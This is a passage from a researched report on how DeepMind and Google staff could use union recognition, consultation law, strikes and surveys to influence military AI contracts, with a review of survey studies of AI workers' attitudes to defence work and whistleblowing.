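For statutory recognition, the *Trade Union and Labour Relations (Consolidation) Act 1992* defines collective bargaining as negotiations on pay, hours and holidays, unless the two sides agree to add other matters. Google could therefore recognise the unions and still refuse to discuss work for the Pentagon. The unions' formal request, Unite the Union's *Petition in Support of Union Recognition at Google UK*, asks staff to support bargaining on the same three subjects and doesn't mention military work.

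Employees told Steinhorn that DeepMind now argues they can't use bargaining to decide which contracts and technologies they work on. DeepMind is right that the law doesn't require it to negotiate about this, but it is free to do so.

Such an agreement would be harder to enforce than one on pay. The committee can impose a legally binding bargaining procedure only for the three listed subjects. British law also presumes that an ordinary collective agreement is not a binding contract unless it contains a statement that it is. Employers and unions usually settle some matters themselves, though. In its annual report for 2025–26, the Central Arbitration Committee counted 19 voluntary agreements and no case in which it had to impose a procedure.

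A recognised union also gains some rights to information. If the two sides can't agree what the employer should disclose for bargaining, the union can ask the committee for an order (Lewis Silkin, 2026). But the information must concern subjects the union bargains over. The 1992 Act also exempts information that the employer received in confidence or that would harm national security if disclosed. A draft military contract could fall under both exemptions. Employers must consult a recognised union about large redundancies and transfers of staff to another business. They must also consult it about safety and training if it asks. If a contract required new training for engineers, the union might learn of it through that consultation, but probably after the contract was signed.

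### Consultation under European rules

EU Directive 2002/14/EC gives employees a right to information and consultation that doesn't depend on bargaining over pay. It covers companies with at least 50 employees or workplaces with at least 20, depending on the country. Employers must inform staff representatives about the probable development of the company's activities and finances, and consult them about likely changes in employment and decisions likely to bring "substantial changes in work organisation or in contractual relations".

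In context, "contractual relations" probably means the employer's contracts with its staff, so an agreement with a customer doesn't count by itself. Selling an existing model to an army may change very little about the working day of the model's engineers. The company could have to consult the representatives if it planned to move a team to a secure site or make its members obtain clearances. A very large contract might also belong in the general information about its activities that the company must give the representatives, but it doesn't have to ask for their views on that information.

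The directive requires that representatives get the information early enough to study it and prepare for consultation, but it sets no number of days. The two sides must consult on changes to work organisation with a view to reaching agreement, which makes little sense after the employer has committed itself. However, the employer can forbid representatives to pass on confidential information, and can withhold information if disclosing it would seriously harm the business.

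Britain kept its version of the directive, the Information and Consultation of Employees Regulations 2004, after leaving the EU. The duty starts only when enough employees ask for it, usually 2%. Google has about 7,000 staff in the UK, according to Muvija M (2026), *Google rejects UK union recognition but offers talks via conciliation body*. If they all counted as one employer's staff, 140 requests would be enough, fewer than the number of people who signed the 2024 letter. Staff could then try to negotiate a list of subjects that included military contracts. If they failed, they would get default rights much like those in the directive.

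The penalties are small. An employer that ignores the regulations risks a fine of up to £75,000, and the committee can't delay or undo a decision the employer should have discussed with it. The duty also falls on the British employer, whose managers may know little about a deal that colleagues negotiated in the United States.

### Customer contracts in American law

American employers must bargain with a recognised union over wages, hours and "other terms and conditions of employment". This phrase is broader than the British list, but the Supreme Court limited it in *First National Maintenance v. NLRB* (1981). The company, which cleaned nursing homes, ended its contract with one home after a dispute over the cleaning fee and dismissed about 35 employees who worked there. Their union had asked to negotiate.

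The court ruled that the company had to bargain over the effects of its decision, such as severance pay, but not over the decision itself. The majority thought a company should have to bargain over that kind of decision only if the benefit to labour relations outweighs the burden on the business, which may need "speed, flexibility, and secrecy". The judges thought the case for compulsory bargaining was even weaker for choices about advertising, product design and finance, because they affect employment only indirectly.

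A contract to supply an army with an existing model looks more like those choices. If a company doesn't have to bargain over ending a contract when 35 people will lose their jobs, it probably doesn't have to bargain over signing one that eliminates no jobs. The company must bargain over a decision's effects "at a meaningful time", but that can be after it has decided. A union and an employer may discuss customers voluntarily, though the union can't insist on the subject to the point of deadlock.

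### What a union could do without a legal duty

A union could still give staff a standing channel to management. Its officials don't work for Google, so they can ask about a contract in public without risking their jobs. Staff could also use regular meetings to ask when a contract comes up for renewal. Members from different parts of the company might learn more by comparing what they know, although confidentiality rules would limit what they could share. Stan (2026) reports in *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters* that Google agreed in November to let a third union, Prospect, recruit at its UK offices after unions gained a legal right to enter workplaces.

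Unions can also give some protection to people who speak up. British employers may not punish staff for belonging to a union or taking part in its activities. After the committee accepts an application, neither side may dismiss, discipline or threaten workers to influence the result. If an employer defies an order to remedy a breach of this rule, the committee can declare the union recognised. These protections would not cover an engineer who leaked a draft contract.

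A union might negotiate over rules such as DeepMind's lifelong ban on disparaging the company. Google said it would ease the ban for new employees, according to IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* (2026), and Steinhorn reports that it is looking at changing existing contracts too. Sofia Liguori, who campaigned publicly against the ban, had helped the union effort before she resigned. A recognised union could press for such changes on behalf of employees who want to stay.

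The CWU told Nolan that the campaign would include "research strikes", in which employees would stop work on core products such as Gemini. British law protects a strike only if it is mainly about matters such as employment terms, the allocation of work or discipline. A strike against a customer may not qualify. In *BBC v Hearn* (1977), a union threatened to stop the broadcast of a football final to South Africa in protest at apartheid, and the Court of Appeal held that this was not a trade dispute. Lord Denning suggested it might have become one if the union had first asked for a contract term letting its members refuse such broadcasts. In a later case, Lord Cross doubted that a union could turn a political dispute into an industrial one that way.

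DeepMind staff are asking for this kind of right, and if Google refused it, they would have a better argument that a strike was lawful. They would still need to hold a formal ballot and give notice.

A strike could also put pressure on Google after it had signed a contract, so staff would need early notice less than they do for a petition. Employees told Steinhorn, whose article is sympathetic to the union, that they are hard to replace and that DeepMind worries about losing them. But the proposed group is only about a quarter of the roughly 4,000 people DeepMind employed in 2024. Google could ask staff elsewhere to keep Gemini running, and the Pentagon could keep using a model it already had.

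### Colleagues and managers who object

Hewett acknowledges in the statement that some staff oppose unionising, but there is no public count of them. Recognition would cover everyone in the group, including people who never joined the union. A researcher who negotiates a high salary alone might not want a union to bargain over pay. One who supports defence work, as some people on Google's drone-swarm entry did, might resent a representative who campaigns against it. Supporters of defence work could accept an individual right to refuse it more easily than a ban on military customers, because a right to refuse would still let them do the work.

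Managers can argue that choosing customers is their job. They answer for the company's losses if a deal fails, and a customer needs to know who can make promises on the company's behalf. The Supreme Court's concern about speed and secrecy applies especially to a military bid, which a leak might ruin. These are good arguments against a union veto but weaker ones against consultation, because managers would still decide. The European directive, for example, entitles representatives to give an opinion and receive a reasoned response, but the employer doesn't have to follow the opinion.

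Secrecy is harder to reconcile with consultation. A company could show a draft contract to a few elected representatives and bind them to confidentiality, as the directive allows. The representatives would then have to judge whether their colleagues would object, without being able to ask them.

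## What surveys and interviews of AI workers show

Most of the cases described so far became public because somebody protested, leaked a document, resigned or went to court, so they are a biased sample of deployment decisions. If leaders told staff about a contract early and nobody minded, or dropped a plan after a few quiet objections, journalists had nothing to report. The known cases therefore probably exaggerate how often staff learn late and how angry they are. They also leave out contracts that staff never discovered, which biases the sample the other way. Surveys and interviews can reach workers who never made the news, although few of them reply.

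### How much staff know about who is paying

*“Cool Projects” or “Expanding the Efficiency of the Murderous American War Machine?”* (Aiken, Kagan and Page, 2020) reports a spring 2020 survey that asked AI professionals about working for the Pentagon. It was done for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research group at Georgetown University. The survey went to about 4,000 people chosen at random from LinkedIn profiles at AI companies in six American cities, and 160 (4%) replied. A later CSET summary, *DOD and the U.S. Tech Sector Relationship*, gives 164 replies and a response rate of 1.4%.

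Only 17% said they always knew who funded the projects they worked on, and 31% (including that 17%) said they knew more than half of the time. These projects were already under way, and staff presumably know even less about contracts their company is still negotiating.

In the same survey, just over half of the respondents said they had worked for an organisation with Pentagon contracts, but only about a quarter said their current employer had them. According to contract records, 63% worked at a company that had held a Pentagon contract at some point since 2015. Aiken and colleagues considered the survey answers and the records broadly similar, and part of the gap must come from contracts that had ended or that respondents did not think worth counting. But some respondents probably did not know that the military was a customer. Most respondents worked at companies with more than 10,000 employees,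 where Vaughan's structural secrecy would be enough to explain this.

Some workers have to guess who the customer is. *It's about power* (Widder, Zhen and colleagues, 2023) describes an engineer who was improving a telecommunications product. After a manager mentioned that AT&T was the main client, the engineer concluded from what the device did that its main use was tracking by the National Security Agency. He felt he had no power to change anything because the product "was already deployed". A data worker interviewed for *The Future of Tech Labor* (2025), a study of labour organisers in the computing industry, realised only afterwards that the data they had labelled might have helped to train weapons, and said nobody had asked them if it was okay.

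Staff who review products can also learn about them late. Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023), in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, interviewed 25 people, most of whom worked or had worked on responsible AI at technology companies. Product teams often consulted these specialists after training a model and just before deploying it, when a serious objection would delay the launch. The specialists had better experiences when teams came to them at the design stage, because their advice could still change a product's direction. One director at a large company said he had never needed to consult its fairness team. Frequent reorganisations, which gave one intern three bosses in three months, also broke up the relationships through which specialists heard about products.

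Ali and colleagues studied product launches, where engineers know about the product first and reviewers may be the last to hear. Their interviews provide little evidence about contracts, which engineers and reviewers alike may not know about. OpenAI and Microsoft's Deployment Safety Board also had the problem of reviewers hearing late.

### Staff who support defence work

Only opponents sign petitions against military contracts, but the CSET survey also included supporters and people who were neutral. In that survey, 38% of respondents felt positive about working on an AI project funded by the Pentagon, nearly 40% were neutral, and less than a quarter felt negative, including just 7% who were extremely negative.

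When Aiken and colleagues asked for the most convincing reason to work on Pentagon projects, about 65% of respondents mentioned doing good, most often for their country. One wrote of "helping protect my country and its citizens". Research and funding, including access to unusual data and equipment, came up in 40% of answers, and some answers mentioned both. Just under half of respondents chose civic duty from a list of benefits, and a similar share chose the chance to influence the Pentagon. People who had already worked on Pentagon projects were more positive than those who hadn't, perhaps because the experience reassured them, or because people who dislike such work avoid it.

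Opponents mostly cited harm, which 59% of respondents gave as the most convincing argument against the work. One respondent called much of what the Pentagon does "basically pointless murder". Others had practical complaints, such as limits on publishing their results.

Aiken and colleagues also ran an experiment in which they described one of five hypothetical contracts to each respondent. Of those shown a contract to predict extreme weather for disaster relief in the United States, 86% were willing to work on it, compared with 42% of those shown a contract to build augmented-reality headsets for American soldiers in combat. The 42% was only eight of 19 people, but the difference between humanitarian and battlefield work was statistically significant.

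A larger survey by RAND, a research organisation, had similar results. It collected 1,178 replies from software engineers at Silicon Valley companies and defence contractors and from graduates of leading computer science universities. CSET's summary says most were comfortable with a wide range of military uses, but 71% were uncomfortable with AI using lethal force unsupervised. At three large software companies, at least a third of respondents were uncomfortable with lethal uses, according to ExecutiveGov's *Study Finds No Unbridgeable Divide Between Pentagon, Silicon Valley*. The Pentagon paid for the research, according to a planning document for the study, *Exploring the Civil-Military Divide*. Only 1.1% of those contacted replied, and people who distrust the military may have been less willing to take part.

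Some future staff share this enthusiasm. In *Cost-of-Ethics Crisis* (2026), a survey of computer science students in Canada and the United States, one student wrote that it "would be an honor to serve my country through my work". Others said their answer would depend on the project.

The CSET and RAND surveys predate the "any lawful use" contracts of 2026, and their results may not apply to them. Respondents cared most about what the military would do with the technology. An "any lawful use" contract could cover both the weather forecasts and the headsets, so an engineer who would gladly work on one but refuse the other can't tell which they are being asked to support. So even supporters of defence work have a reason to want the details before their company signs.

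### What staff do when they object

In the CSET experiment, respondents imagined that their employer was still considering a bid, which is earlier than staff heard about most of the contracts in this history. Across all five contracts, 36% said they would express interest in joining the project, 24% would do nothing and 20% would avoid working on it. The most popular forms of protest were avoiding the project and speaking to a superior. Very few considered resigning, protesting publicly or speaking out under their own name. If people behaved as they predicted, leaders who gave early notice would hear from volunteers and from staff with private objections, but would seldom face public protest. Respondents were split on whether their input mattered to company decisions about funding, with 46% saying it did and 35% disagreeing.

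Developers also expect to comply with requests that trouble them. *A New Digital Divide?* (Miklian and Hoelscher, 2025) surveyed 421 software developers in the San Francisco Bay Area by smartphone in mid-2024. More than half had regretted the social impact of a project at their current company. The survey also asked what they would do under pressure to restrict people's freedoms, for example by building a security feature that could be used to spy on citizens. About 74% said they would build it anyway, and 26% said they would refuse or escalate the issue. Miklian and Hoelscher suggest that people comply to protect their jobs, out of duty, or because they think somebody else would do the work. Not all the developers were AI specialists, and people may act differently when the request is real.

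Widder and colleagues collected accounts of what people had done. In 2022 they asked software engineers whether they had ever had ethical concerns about a system they were asked to work on. They received 115 survey responses and interviewed 21 of the respondents. The most common concern was military use, which 17 people raised. Five of them mentioned navigation software for autonomous drones.

The results depended partly on how much of the business an objection threatened. When an engineer reported a fault in a simulation of construction cranes, the company investigated and fixed it. When the same engineer warned on another project that rounding map coordinates would wrongly deny people flood insurance, a manager threatened to fire him. Objections to a whole product or industry could seldom be met without shutting it down. An engineer at a payday lender saw no point in raising such a concern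 because he expected the founders to let him leave.

Refusing work or resigning sometimes had an effect. An engineer refused to rush out an update to hospital software and told his manager to discipline or fire him. Managers then reconsidered whether they needed the update. A client cancelled a project after the contractor working on it resigned. But when another respondent turned down a contract, the company hired someone else. Several people said savings or family support had made it easier to act, while others had dependants or a work visa tied to their job. The threat of leaving, which Hirschman calls "exit", is therefore stronger from some employees than from others, even when they object equally strongly.

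One respondent's company let employees decline to work on software for military use. DeepMind's union campaigners are asking for a similar right. Such a right lets individuals follow their conscience without stopping the contract, but they can use it only if someone tells them that the customer is military.

### What the number of signatures means

Nearly 5,000 people signed the 2018 petition against Project Maven, about 6% of Google's roughly 80,000 full-time staff. The other 94% did not necessarily approve of the contract.

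A petition can understate opposition even when the opponents are a minority of staff, as the CSET proportions illustrate. If a quarter of Google's staff had felt negative about military work, there would have been 20,000 objectors, and only one in four of them would have signed. If 38% had felt positive, there would also have been about 30,000 supporters, six times the number of signatories. These figures are not estimates of opinion at Google in 2018, since the survey took place two years later at many companies and asked about Pentagon projects in general.

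The significance of a signature count also depends on who signed and which staff it is compared with. A few hundred signatures from the people who train a model could worry leaders more than thousands from people who work on unrelated products. Nolan reported that some Google staff had not heard of the 2026 letter against classified work, so dividing its signatures by Google's whole workforce would treat those staff as having declined to sign.

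### Trust in reporting channels

Employees who know about a problem may not know where to report it. *Call on AI Companies*, an appeal for AI companies to publish their whistleblowing policies, draws on interviews with current and former insiders, many of whom did not know, understand or trust their company's reporting system. One found it uncomfortable even to ask about the procedures. Another expected that using them would bring "subtle, indirect consequences" rather than dismissal. Such consequences would be hard to prove under any anti-retaliation law. The appeal is advocacy, and its interviews can't show how common these doubts are.

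In late 2025, OpenAI was the only major AI company with a public whistleblowing policy, but it had not committed to publishing figures on how staff used its reporting channels, according to Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*

Ali and colleagues interviewed a man who had started his company's work on AI ethics and later left. He expected to be the one to notice a problem close to a launch and have to blow the whistle. He had the information early enough, but he saw no protections for himself and thought he was too exposed to use it.

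Experts seem to mostly agree that companies should check their models before release. For *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (2023), Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues invited 92 experts from leading AI companies, universities and civil society to rate 50 proposed practices, and 51 responded. Of those, 98% agreed that companies should assess a model's risks before deploying it. Respondents from AI companies supported the 50 practices more overall than those from universities or civil society.

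The experts surveyed were less supportive of notifying others. Three of the five practices with the weakest support were notifying other AI companies, affected parties and a government. On a scale from −2 to 2, notifying a government before deployment averaged 0.9, compared with 1.9 for assessing risks. About 14% disagreed that companies should treat an update like a new model, and OpenAI's leaders and directors were divided on the same question over GPT-4 Turbo. The survey measured what experts thought companies should do, so a high score does not mean that any company followed the practice.

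### The people who did not answer

About 96% of the people whom Aiken and colleagues contacted did not respond. When the researchers removed references to defence and national security from the invitation, the response rate hardly changed, which makes it less likely that the subject put people off. The respondents also resembled the wider group in their location and the size of their employers. Their opinions could still have differed from the wider group's, and comparing characteristics such as job title or city would not reveal that.

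Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people to get their 25 interviews, and many declined because of non-disclosure agreements or advice from company lawyers. Four of those who took part refused to be recorded. Someone negotiating a classified contract would have even more reason to decline, so interview studies probably miss the people who know most about the earliest stages of a decision.

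Widder and colleagues recruited through Twitter, programming sites, a developer meetup and channels devoted to software ethics, and they asked specifically for people's ethical concerns. They warn that their results can't show how common any concern is. The 17 military cases out of 115 are useful for learning what happens to people who object, but not for estimating what share of engineers object to military work.

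None of these studies reports both when a company signed a contract and when its staff learned of it. Selling and Strimling (2026) review the wider literature in *Shaping AI from within* and still describe AI developers' role in regulating their own field as "underexplored". A company could measure the delay fairly easily, since it knows when it signed each contract and could ask a random sample of staff when and how they first heard. An anonymous survey run by an outside body would probably get franker answers, and it could include the staff who were pleased by the news.
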